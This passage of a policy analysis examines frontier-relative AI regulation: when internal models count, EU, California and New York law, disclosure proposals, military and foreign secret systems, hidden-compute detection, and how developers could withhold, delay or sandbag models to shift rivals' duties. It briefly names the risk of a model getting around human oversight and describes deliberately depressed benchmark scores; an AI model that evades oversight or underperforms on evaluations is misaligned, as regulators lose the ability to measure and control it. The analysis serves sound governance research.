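- July 15: Staff begin using X for research.
- October 1: The company announces X.
- December 1: The company puts X on sale.

The table applies each possible starting date to both X's own duties and the threshold.

| X counts from | Date | Threshold on that date | Days of staff use before X counts |
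|---|---|---|---|
| A test during training | May 1 | 162 | 0 |
| The end of training | July 1 | 170 | 0 |
| First internal use | July 15 | 170 | 0 |
| Announcement | October 1 | 170 | 78 |
| Sale | December 1 | 170 | 139 |

If X counts only from its sale, staff use it for 139 days before its developer has any duties under the rule. The small company also keeps its duties 153 days longer than it would if X had counted from the end of training.

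Only a date during training is early enough for rules about how to train. But a partly trained model's score keeps changing and may be a poor guide to what the finished model can do. The end of training is also hard to date, because a company can keep fine-tuning a model it already uses and can split it into several variants that develop separately.

The risks that METR studied begin when a developer first uses a model internally, so that is the natural date for the developer's own duties to begin. But there may be no obvious first day. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model can move gradually from experiments to everyday work, gaining permissions and connections to other systems along the way.

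Announcement and sale are much easier to verify, but the company chooses both dates, and a model it never sells would never count under a rule based on sale. Such a rule would also have to specify whether a limited release like that of Mythos Preview is enough. Announcement has an advantage when the model sets a threshold that other companies must follow, because those companies can find out about it. If the model hasn't been announced, a regulator could still publish an updated threshold without naming the model, although rivals might guess which one it is.

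### The EU's market test

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. The Act excludes research and development before then, so on a plain reading it would not cover X until December.

Kwon and Casper think the Act reaches further, because it also regulates AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Before staff can do much with a model, the company usually has to build it into a system with tools, permissions and connections to its infrastructure. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, treats a provider's model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. X would then count as placed on the market from July. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research and development, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models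 doesn't qualify.

A serious obstacle to this argument is that the same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The dispute is therefore about whether a model that helps to build the next product is "essential" to providing it. A developer could argue that its engineers managed without X until July. The Commission could answer that the company now depends on X, and this answer becomes more persuasive as AI does more of the work. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that key boundaries in the Act are untested.

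On their reading, internal deployment triggers the Act only if it takes place in the EU, so a company that used X only at its San Francisco offices would have another argument for leaving it out.

Even if the Act covered X, the Commission would not necessarily learn how capable it was. Under the Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can comply with the Act, providers must report in detail on a model's capabilities when they place it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of its safety procedures, along with reports of serious incidents. This seems to conflict with their argument from Recital 97, since a model that already counts as placed on the market should presumably need the detailed report too.

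### California and New York

American state law deals with internal use more directly. The provisions in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, are nearly identical. Both require a public transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which they define as making it available to a third party. But large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review those assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter.

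Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to how many staff use a model, how much computing power it takes or how heavily the company relies on its output. In the example, X's developer could argue that use by a few research teams in July was not extensive. The quarterly summary should at least mention any catastrophic risk from X by about the end of September, before the public has heard of the model.

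These summaries are about risk, though, and the laws do not require them to include the underlying test results. California could learn that a company considers its best internal model safe without learning how that model compares with anyone else's. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could miss a highly capable internal model trained with less compute.

The two laws differ in how the state might discover that something is missing.

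| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must register | No | Yes, and renew every two years |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who handle critical safety risks | None |

Registration gives New York a list of developers but not of their models. Whistleblower protection could do more to expose a secret model, but only if an employee understands that the model should have been reported and is willing to take the personal risk. The protection covers safety staff, who may not be the employees who know the most about a new model's abilities.

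### Why regulators stay in the dark

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws and in a federal bill introduced in September 2025. One is unclear scope, such as the undefined word "extensively". Another is that the laws require assessments at fixed points, while an internal model can change every day. They describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, yet the company has nothing to disclose if it considers each change too small to matter. Under the EU's Code of Practice, providers should reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but they decide for themselves which changes are material.

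Regulators still don't know which internal models exist. When a company sells a model, customers, researchers, journalists and competitors examine it, but nobody outside the company examines a model used only internally. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have to know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because a regulator may need information to establish its authority over a company, and need that authority to get the information. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans before testing a drug.

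A frontier-relative rule, whose threshold depends on the best model anywhere, makes this circularity worse because a company may not know whether its model is covered until someone else has reported theirs. Under a fixed compute threshold, a company at least knows that its own model is covered and can report it.

### A proposal for disclosure

Charnock and colleagues have proposed what developers should disclose about models that do important internal work, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the company's infrastructure. They include models that are also sold to customers, because the same model may have far more access and autonomy inside the company.

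The proposal covers capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Under usage, for example, a developer would state how long its models work without human direction and what share of changes to its training process human experts review. Under governance, it would state roughly how many employees have access.

The part on capabilities matters most for finding the frontier. Developers would explain how an internal model relates to their public ones and where it is markedly better, for instance in hacking. They would also disclose the share of internal computing power that goes to these models, since a model can do more with more computing power. They would publish its scores on a few public benchmarks, with new scores due after every major update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

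This would be a large improvement on risk summaries, but it would not be enough to rank companies. Developers would choose the benchmarks they considered most relevant, so two rivals might report different ones. Charnock and colleagues suggest RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and programming, but concede that the strongest models may be close to saturating both. Two results would also be too few for a score on Epoch AI's index. To rank companies, a regulator would have to require them all to report results on the same, longer list of benchmarks, and update the list as models saturated the tests.

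### The case against telling

The main objection to disclosure is that it reveals trade secrets. If a developer discloses a new model family, its competitors learn about a training run well before release. Figures on how the developer divides its computing power can show them which research it thinks is promising. A public description of a powerful unreleased model and its safeguards could also help a thief choose a target and plan an attack.

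Disclosure might also speed up the race. If one company revealed that it was shifting computing power from customers to internal research, its rivals could feel compelled to do the same. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence about its progress.

Charnock and colleagues answer that most of these risks are manageable. The public could get summaries, some delayed, while regulators and trusted evaluators received the details in confidence. This is mostly convincing for finding the frontier, because the regulator needs to know how capable a model is and much less about how the company built it. Anthropic's conduct supports the distinction. It redacted much of what METR had learned about its research but published capability scores for three unreleased models a month later, evidently thinking that scores revealed less than methods.

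The drawback of confidential filing is that outsiders can't examine the evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they should be able to examine it and reach their own conclusions, and that otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She adds that competitors mostly learn from one another through published work, because private exchanges are socially and legally difficult. That is a reason to publish safety methods, but companies are afraid of competitors learning their training methods, and evidence about how quickly a company is improving often contains both.

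A confidential register would also put several companies' secrets in one place, making it a target for theft. Scores alone would attract thieves much less than weights or training methods would, which is another reason for a regulator to collect only what it needs.

### Ordinary reasons for holding a model back

A company may keep a finished model to itself because it needs time to test the model, improve its alignment or secure its weights, even if it has no interest in influencing a rule. Cotra notes that in September OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Outside evaluation also takes time, and METR needs at least one or two weeks just to measure a time horizon.

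Delaying the release of a model with hacking skills gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their cryptographic findings while they and others moved to newer encryption, and consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. A company can therefore stay silent partly because officials have asked it to. It may also keep a very large model internal because serving it to millions of customers would cost too much, or because the model is worth more for training smaller ones.

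All this makes it hard to prove that a company withheld a model to influence a rule. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has this motive. A company with the motive would hold its model for three months 90% of the time, and a company without it would do so 70% of the time for ordinary reasons. After seeing a three-month delay, the regulator should raise its estimate to

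(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 12.5%

The delay is almost no evidence that the rule changed the company's decision, because ordinary delays are so common. Motives can also be mixed. A company that really needs another month of safety testing may also be pleased about the effect on its competitors. An investigator would probably need internal messages or a witness to show that the rule made the difference.

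## Military, classified and foreign state systems

A legislature can require companies to report their internal models, but it can seldom require the same of a military and has no authority over a foreign state. Either could have the most capable model, so anyone drafting a frontier-relative rule has to decide how to treat systems that regulators may not see.

These systems come in four kinds: commercial models running on classified networks, commercial models trained further for defence, models a state has built itself, and models a foreign state keeps secret. Some kinds are considerably more likely than others to include a model better than the public ones.

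### Commercial models on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The networks handle classified data (Impact Level 6) and top secret data (Impact Level 7). DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) notes that some of the eight may not yet have had full authorisation.

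Copying a model to a secure network doesn't make it more capable, and it takes time. In its January AI strategy, the Pentagon ordered officials to arrange for the latest models to reach the military within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). At a rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, public frontier models improve by about 1.2 points in 30 days, so even if the Pentagon meets its target, its copies will usually be slightly behind the public frontier.

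In practice, classified military systems may be further behind public models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports an official's claim to have achieved as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. One reason was that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, didn't let the official build agents. GenAI.mil handles only unclassified data, so this is indirect evidence about classified networks, but those networks have stricter security rules, which probably cause more delay.

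The Pentagon has also been removing the models of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, from its systems. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said that by September about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models. Most of these systems will therefore lack the best model whenever Anthropic has it.

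The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, is an exception. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the agency was using versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally. The agency's deputy director did not disclose whether any developer had given it an unreleased model. If one has, the NSA may be running a more capable model than any disclosed, but the developer would have the same model, so a rule that counted internal models would already include it.

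### Commercial models adapted for defence

Further training could make a military version of a model more capable than the public one. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes including warfighting and intelligence, and that these prototypes became the basis of tools now on classified networks.

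Such a model could lead in a narrow field, especially if it was trained on classified data that was not used to train any public model. It is less likely to lead in general, because $200 million is enough to adapt a model but probably not to develop a new one that beats everything on the market. A separate reference for each field would therefore show the difference better than a general index. No published test results show how large the difference is.

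*Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the contract papers also include disputed language in which the Pentagon sought an OpenAI system that would rarely refuse a request. Fewer refusals can raise a score without adding ability. Suppose a public model could solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses half of them, regardless of difficulty. It would score 40%, while a version with the same skills that never refused would score 80%. To find out whether defence training had made the model more capable, a tester would have to compare it with a public model whose safeguards were off.

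### Models built by a state

Little public evidence suggests that any government has built a frontier model of its own, and American officials behave as if theirs has not. Michael told reporters that relying on a single company's model had been a mistake, because that company might have fallen behind. Cyber Command and the NSA have set up a task force to put models from OpenAI, Google and others on their most sensitive networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The agencies would have less need to hurry if they had a better model of their own.

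This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The Pentagon's strategy has classified annexes, and a secret programme could exist without the knowledge of the officials who buy commercial models. The government is also acquiring more computing power. *State of AI* (Benaich, 2026) reports that two investment firms, Carlyle and KKR, won $2 billion contracts to build large data centres for the US Army. Still, a state would also need researchers who know the leading companies' methods, and most such researchers work for those companies.

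### Models that a foreign state keeps secret

For an American or European regulator, China is the most plausible foreign candidate. Its public models are strong. By Benaich's account, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 scored 94.6% as high as Claude Opus 4.6 on one coding benchmark, at about a fifteenth of the price. But in the AI Security Institute's internal tests in 2025, open-weight models, many of the best of them Chinese, were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. If a similar gap remains, a secret Chinese model would have to be at least that far ahead of China's public ones to exceed the disclosed frontier. METR's estimates imply a lead of roughly four to six months for American companies' internal models, so a Chinese model above the disclosed frontier is possible but would require an unusually large secret lead.

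A state could gain the abilities of an unreleased American model without training one by stealing its weights. Copying a model's behaviour is slower but needs no break-in. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from Claude through 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A state that made a discovery like the cryptographic weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December would have good reason to use it secretly, so the absence of such an announcement from a state is only weak evidence that it lacks a comparable model.

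### Leaving military systems out

The simplest approach is to ignore military, classified and foreign state systems. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that governments or private companies market or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU had limited power to include them, because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. A model that OpenAI sells to the public stays within the Act even if the Pentagon also runs a copy, but a version made only for the Pentagon would probably fall outside it. Under Recital 24, an excluded system comes back into scope if someone uses it for civilian purposes, even temporarily. The article mentions AI systems rather than general-purpose models, which leaves some doubt about whether the exclusion covers a model that a company supplies only to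 armed forces.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also does not cover national defence, and it lets countries exempt activities that protect national security, provided those activities comply with international law. California's SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect national security, among other reasons.

These provisions determine whether a military system has duties, but not whether it should raise the threshold for everyone else. A rule could exempt a system from duties and still count it in the reference. Suppose the best public model scores 174, a defence-only model scores 180, and the margin is 10 points. Leaving out the defence model sets the threshold at 164 instead of 170, so developers with models between those scores keep duties that the drafters meant to lift.

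For now, excluding these systems probably makes little difference to the result. The American military mostly uses commercial models and gets them late, so its best model is rarely better than the companies' best internal model. That would change if a government built its own leading model, or if a company reserved its best model for the military.

### A sealed report to a cleared body

A rule could instead require the holder of a secret system to send its score to officials with security clearance, who would use the score without publishing it. The closest existing arrangement is in President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which tells several agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

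Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. The order does not require the military to submit its own systems, so a frontier-relative rule would need to add that requirement. The NSA would be well placed to compare military and commercial models, since it already tests commercial ones and is part of the Pentagon.

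Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the result. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework that sets out the procedure is unclassified but unpublished. In August, officials showed the framework to a few companies but did not let them photograph it, so even those companies are working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A lawsuit by Protect Democracy later produced 132 pages of records, but the public learned very little from them (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

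*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, and that neither term is clearly defined. If "state-of-the-art" means close to the best model, this is a frontier-relative rule whose reference and margin are both secret. A small company can't tell whether its next model will be covered, and has no figures it could use to challenge the decision. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that American officials worry about.

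Some of this is classified for good reason, since publishing the NSA's hacking tests would make them more likely to end up in models' training data and would show attackers which weaknesses the agency considers serious. But that argument applies much more to the test questions than to the definition of a covered model or the right to appeal. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to regulate frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to assess the models, where outsiders can question the work. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it wants to use the models it assesses.

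Sealed testing can also displace public testing. In June, Senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If those reports are right, the public would know less about the most capable disclosed models, even as the government learned more about the actual frontier.

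### What a published threshold gives away

Suppose a cleared body counts a secret model and publishes only the resulting threshold. Since T = F − m, anyone who knows the margin can work out the reference:

F = T + m

If the threshold is set 10 points below the best model's score, and the best public score is 174, everyone expects a threshold of 164. If the body announces 170, it reveals that a model scoring 180 exists, which is about five months ahead of the public frontier at the recent rate of progress. The date of the announcement also suggests when the developer finished the model. If the threshold doesn't change, rivals can infer that there is probably nothing new to find.

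The body could round thresholds down to the nearest 5 points, so that a threshold of 170 would mean only that the best model scored at least 180 and less than 185. It could also update the threshold twice a year, so that the figure would be out of date by the time anyone analysed it. Either measure makes the rule less accurate, and neither fully hides a large lead.

It is safer to keep the threshold secret and tell each developer only whether its model is covered, but the answers still reveal information about the threshold. A developer that knew the threshold lay within a 20-point range could submit a model scoring in the middle, then one scoring in the middle of the remaining half. Five answers would narrow the range to 20 / 2⁵, or about 0.6 points. The executive order allows developers to ask this kind of question about models under development. The body could limit the number of questions,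 but a company with many models of different sizes would still learn a lot just by following the rules.

An absolute threshold, such as the ability to break into a certain kind of network, shows what the government considers dangerous but not how capable the best secret model is.

### Looking for hidden computing

Domestic laws and sealed reports won't work on a foreign state that doesn't want to cooperate. Its rivals can still estimate its computing power, because large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Two states that distrust each other could also agree to mutual checks.

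The difficulty of the search depends on the size of the training run. The table's figures are based on chips like Nvidia's H100 running for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Each chip is assumed to need 1.4 kilowatts, including power for cooling and other equipment.

| Training run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
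| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.9 million | 4,000 megawatts |

Newer chips would reduce both numbers, and a longer run would need fewer chips.

The checks would begin with chip records. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could add up each factory's output and subtract the chips that owners had declared, lost or scrapped. Any chips left over may be hidden. But if a country owned 5 million chips and the records were accurate to within 1%, up to 50,000 could be missing without anyone noticing, enough for a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

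Export records miss smuggled chips. American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March, alleging he had helped smuggle $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to China. If those were H100 servers at about $300,000 for eight chips, they held around 67,000 chips, enough for roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Many buyers may have shared them, in which case no single buyer could have used that much compute to train a model. Export records also miss chips that a country makes itself. Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 on Huawei chips, so a full count would need records from Chinese factories as well as American companies.

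*Data-centre detection* uses satellite images to look for construction, cooling equipment and large electrical connections. It works well for a new site with hundreds of thousands of chips, but a smaller cluster could occupy part of an existing data centre, an underground site or an ordinary factory building.

*Power use* helps analysts find sites that look innocent from above. They can compare a building's electricity supply and waste heat with its supposed purpose. A secret 4,000-megawatt project would be very hard to explain, because it would use the output of several large nuclear reactors. A 40-megawatt project would be easier to hide, since it would use only 4% of the power of a 1,000-megawatt data-centre campus. A state that controls its own grid can also falsify the meter readings. Power use shows that the chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model or serving customers.

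*Inspectors* can answer that by counting the chips at a declared site, examining logs, and repeating a few randomly chosen parts of a training run on a computer both sides trust, to see whether the results match. Suppose a country declares 1,000 computing halls and uses three of them for a secret project. Inspectors who visit 200 at random have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of entering at least one of the three. If the project is at an undeclared site, their chance is zero unless they can demand access to any place they suspect. States are likely to resist that demand most strongly at military bases, where a military project would probably be.

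*Whistleblowers* could expose a project that leaves no visible trace. If 300 people know about it and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 78%. If each has a 0.05% chance, the total falls to 14%. The lower individual chance may be more realistic for a state that picks loyal staff, watches them and punishes the families of those who report. Rewards and offers of asylum could make reporting more likely.

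These methods support one another, but a government that owns the chip factory, runs the grid and commands the security service can defeat several at once. On these assumptions, a determined state could plausibly hide a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Hiding one of 10²⁸ FLOP would be extremely difficult, and the difficulty of hiding one of 10²⁷ FLOP falls in between.

### From computing power to capability

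An estimate of hidden computing would be directly useful for a threshold tied to the largest training run. A rule based on capability would also require inferring the model's capability from that estimate, which is a much less reliable step.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that a regulator could once estimate the capability of a company's next model from its training compute, because pretraining followed fairly predictable scaling laws. Caputo thought pretraining might be reaching its limits, which now looks wrong. Caputo's warning against relying on training compute has held up better, because reasoning models became important anyway.

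Better algorithms are the first thing that weakens the link between compute and capability. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If a state could hide a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, its model would match one trained by public methods with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP if its algorithms were a year ahead, or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they were a year behind. Outsiders who didn't know which was true would face a ninefold range in equivalent compute even if they had counted every chip correctly. Some of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a run small enough to hide may also be large enough to produce a leading model.

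Using more computing power when a model answers also weakens the link between training compute and capability. On the AI Security Institute's 32-step network, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with a large budget but only 9.8 with 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). Benaich reports that the institute found no sign of a plateau as the budget grew. Training compute was the same in both cases, so an estimate based on it alone would have missed the improvement. A state with a modest model and many chips could do better on some tasks than a company with a stronger model and fewer chips to run it on.

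A state may have a capable model even if estimates of its computing power are low, because it can download an open-weight model or steal a closed one and then need only enough chips to run it. A high estimate can also mislead, because the state may be using its chips to forecast the weather, simulate nuclear weapons or train a model badly.

A regulator therefore shouldn't convert an estimate of hidden computing into a score and use it as F. If the estimate was too high, a model that might not exist would raise the threshold, and developers of real models would escape their duties. The regulator would do better to use the estimate as a reason to demand an inspection, or to warn that the recorded frontier may be too low.

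## How withholding or delaying a model changes rivals' obligations

A company that keeps the most capable model secret can indirectly change its competitors' legal duties. Under a coverage rule, hiding the model keeps the threshold lower than it should be.

### Four developers and one threshold

In an invented example, a coverage rule has a margin of 10 points. Developer A has a public model that scores 150 and an unreleased one that scores 160. The best models of B, C and D are all public and score 147, 141 and 138.

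| What the regulator counts | Reference | Threshold | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models only | 150 | 140 | A, B and C |
| A's unreleased model as well | 160 | 150 | A |
| Public models only, if A's best one scored 143 | 147 | 137 | A, B, C and D |

B and C have duties in the first case only because A's best model doesn't count. If the rule counted unreleased models and A disclosed its own, B and C would lose their duties without changing anything. In the last case, A also holds back the model that scores 150, so B's model becomes the reference and the rule covers D too. A's secrecy therefore adds to its rivals' duties. Under a fixed threshold, those duties would not depend on what A withheld or disclosed.

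A cannot push the reference below the best model that somebody else has disclosed. In the last case, the threshold would be 137 even if A had published nothing. A can therefore move the threshold by at most its lead over the next developer, which is 13 points here. Real leads are probably smaller. If the leading American companies are usually within three months of one another, the leader can move the threshold by about 3.5 points at the recent rate of progress. That matters only to developers whose models fall within those 3.5 points.

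Secrecy by C or D doesn't affect the threshold, since neither has the best model. If B also had a secret model that scored 160, A could not keep the threshold down by itself, because B could raise it at any time by disclosing its model. Both would have to stay silent, though they could do so without an agreement.

A can also prevent a threshold from rising much more easily than it can lower it. Hobbhahn and colleagues call lowering a threshold counterintuitive, because models keep improving. A could lower it only if the rule counted just the models currently on sale and A withdrew its best one.

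### Availability rules and lead-dependent duties

Under an availability rule, a developer's decision to release or withhold a model can change its rivals' obligations. Suppose a government requires an export licence for any closed model that is more capable than the best open-weight one. The best open-weight model is D's, which scores 138, so A, B and C all need licences. If D publishes the weights of a new model that scores 145, C no longer needs a licence, but if D withholds them, C still does.

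Withholding a model burdens rivals here too, but D has the influence, and A's secret model is irrelevant. D can even announce the new model's score without helping C, because foreign buyers still can't download the model. Withholding may also cost D little, because it can sell access to the new model from its own servers while C's licence requirement stays in place.

Lead-dependent duties work differently, because rivals' secrecy affects what the leader must do. Suppose A must delay its next model whenever it is at least 10 points ahead. A's best model scores 160 and B's best public model scores 147, so A has to wait. But B also has an unreleased model that scores 155. If B discloses it, A's lead shrinks to 5 points and A can go ahead. If B keeps quiet, A has to wait while B catches up, so B is better off keeping quiet even if disclosure would impress investors.

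The burden of proof in Anthropic's Appendix A reverses B's position, because B's silence would free A from the duty. To make A wait, B would have to show convincingly that it was far behind, and few companies would want their customers to hear that.

| | Coverage rule | Availability rule | Lead-dependent duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the result | The leader | Whoever has released the best model | The leader's closest rivals |
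| Effect of keeping a model secret | More rivals stay covered | Rivals' models stay restricted | The leader waits or goes ahead, depending on the burden of proof |
| Effect of announcing it without release | Rivals go free, if announced models count | None | The leader may go ahead |

A leader may also hide its own model to escape a duty that depends on the size of its lead. If an outside body enforced the 10-point rule and knew only about A's public model, A would appear to be 3 points ahead of B and would not have to wait.

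### Withholding, delay, sandbagging and early announcement

Withholding a model permanently is the most expensive way to burden rivals, and the effect wears off. If B improved by 14 points a year, it would need about 11 months to get from 147 to 160. After that, A's hidden model would no longer be the best, so hiding it would have no further effect. A would also have missed the months when customers would have paid most for it.

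A developer gives up less by delaying a model than by withholding it, and even a short delay can have a long effect if the regulator updates the threshold on fixed dates. Suppose the updates come every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, on January 1 and July 1, and A's new model is ready in late December. If A announces it on January 2 instead of December 31, the threshold stays at 140 until July, and B and C have six more months of duties. Fixed dates give developers some certainty, but the leader also knows exactly when a short delay will matter most.

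By sandbagging, A can sell the new model and still keep the threshold low, if the regulator records a score of 150 instead of 160. Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss developers who sandbag to keep their own models out of the high-impact category. They note that a developer could make its model worse on every benchmark, or only on the one that lowers the total most. In their example equation, that benchmark is GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions, where losing 10 percentage points lowers the total by 0.33. The same loss on HumanEval, a programming test, lowers it by 0.20.

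Hobbhahn and colleagues' main deterrent is reputation, since customers may think a low-scoring model is poor. This should work fairly well when the regulator uses the same public benchmarks that companies advertise. It works badly if the official results are confidential, because A could then show customers one set of scores and the regulator another. It also doesn't work for a model that A uses only internally, because that model has no customers. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also let the authority's result override the developer's if the authority gets substantially better performance with the methods the developer claims to have used. That helps only if the authority has access to the model and the staff to test it.

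Announcing a model early raises the reference sooner, so a leader that wanted to burden its rivals would avoid doing so, but a developer further back might benefit. Suppose C claims to have an unreleased model that scores 165. If the regulator accepts the claim, the threshold rises to 155 and C's public model, at 141, is no longer covered. The new model would be covered, but C may have few duties for it until C uses or sells it, and none if the model doesn't exist. Developers could therefore exploit a rule that counts announced models by exaggerating as well as by keeping secrets.

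### When does withholding pay?

The following condition is an illustration rather than a published result. Let H be the total harm that a low threshold does to rivals, and s the share of that harm that comes back to the leader as profit. Let K be the cost of the duties that the leader itself avoids by hiding the model, and L the profit it gives up. Withholding pays if

sH + K > L

The share s is usually well below 1. The money B spends on lawyers doesn't go to A. A gains only if B raises its prices, offers a worse product or leaves the market, and even then some of B's customers will go to D or stop buying.

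Anthropic's accounts give an idea of L for a leading company. Fortune (2026) reported revenue of $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion in the second. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, an increase of about $5.5 billion, along with an operating loss. If a new model accounted for only a tenth of such an increase, or $550 million, and half of that was left after the cost of serving customers, delaying the model by a quarter would cost $275 million.

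Now suppose the rule requires only reports and risk assessments, which cost each developer $20 million a year. This figure is a guess, but it would pay for 50 staff at $400,000 each. If A hides its best model for a quarter, B and C stay covered by the rule and spend $5 million each, so H is $10 million. If s is 30%, A gains $3 million. A might also avoid up to $5 million in duties of its own on the new model. Its total gain is then at most $8 million, and L is about 34 times that.

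The delay would pay off only if the duties cost each developer about $690 million a year. Security requirements might come closer to that than reporting requirements do. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry be able to stop misuse or theft by teams working for the most capable states and by their own employees, including the chief executive. Complying with a rule that required this would cost far more than complying with a reporting rule, but probably still less than a three-month delay would cost the leader.

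Well-timed delays are an exception. On the same assumptions, waiting two days to miss a six-monthly update would cost A about $6 million. B and C would together pay $20 million over the next six months, and 30% of that is also $6 million. A would roughly break even, so light duties could be enough to tempt a company to move a release date by a day or two.

Pauses and release bans give a developer a much stronger motive to stay quiet about a model. Suppose the rule bans covered developers from releasing new models during a particular three months, and B and C each have a model ready that would earn as much as A's. The ban costs them $275 million each. The rule covers A whether or not it discloses its secret model, so A can't sell that model during the ban and loses almost nothing by staying quiet. If A captures 30% of its rivals' losses (s = 30%), it gains $165 million. If the three months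 instead began when each developer reported its model, silence would postpone A's own sales, so A would come out ahead only if it captured more than half of its rivals' losses.

Amodei proposes five elements for American legislation. Three of them (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside companies) would mostly produce information. The other two are speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. If Congress tied those two to the most capable model, its developer could gain a lot by hiding it.

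L can also be much smaller than a quarter's lost profit. A company may already be holding its model for safety tests, and if so, staying silent for a few more weeks costs nothing extra. It can also keep using the model in its own research. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's stock market filing to mean that using AI to build better AI is the core of the company's business plan. Such a company could get much of a model's value without selling it.

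However, large financial commitments make it hard for a company to leave a profitable model unsold for long. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing. About half is due by the end of 2030.

### Raising rivals' costs

Economists have studied this kind of behaviour since the 1980s. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, examined a dominant firm that competes with many small ones. If the dominant firm can make production more expensive for the small firms, they produce less, and it can charge more or sell more. It may also raise its own costs in the process. The strategy still pays if

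(rise in rivals' marginal cost) / (rise in leader's average cost) > 1 + e / ((1 − m)r)

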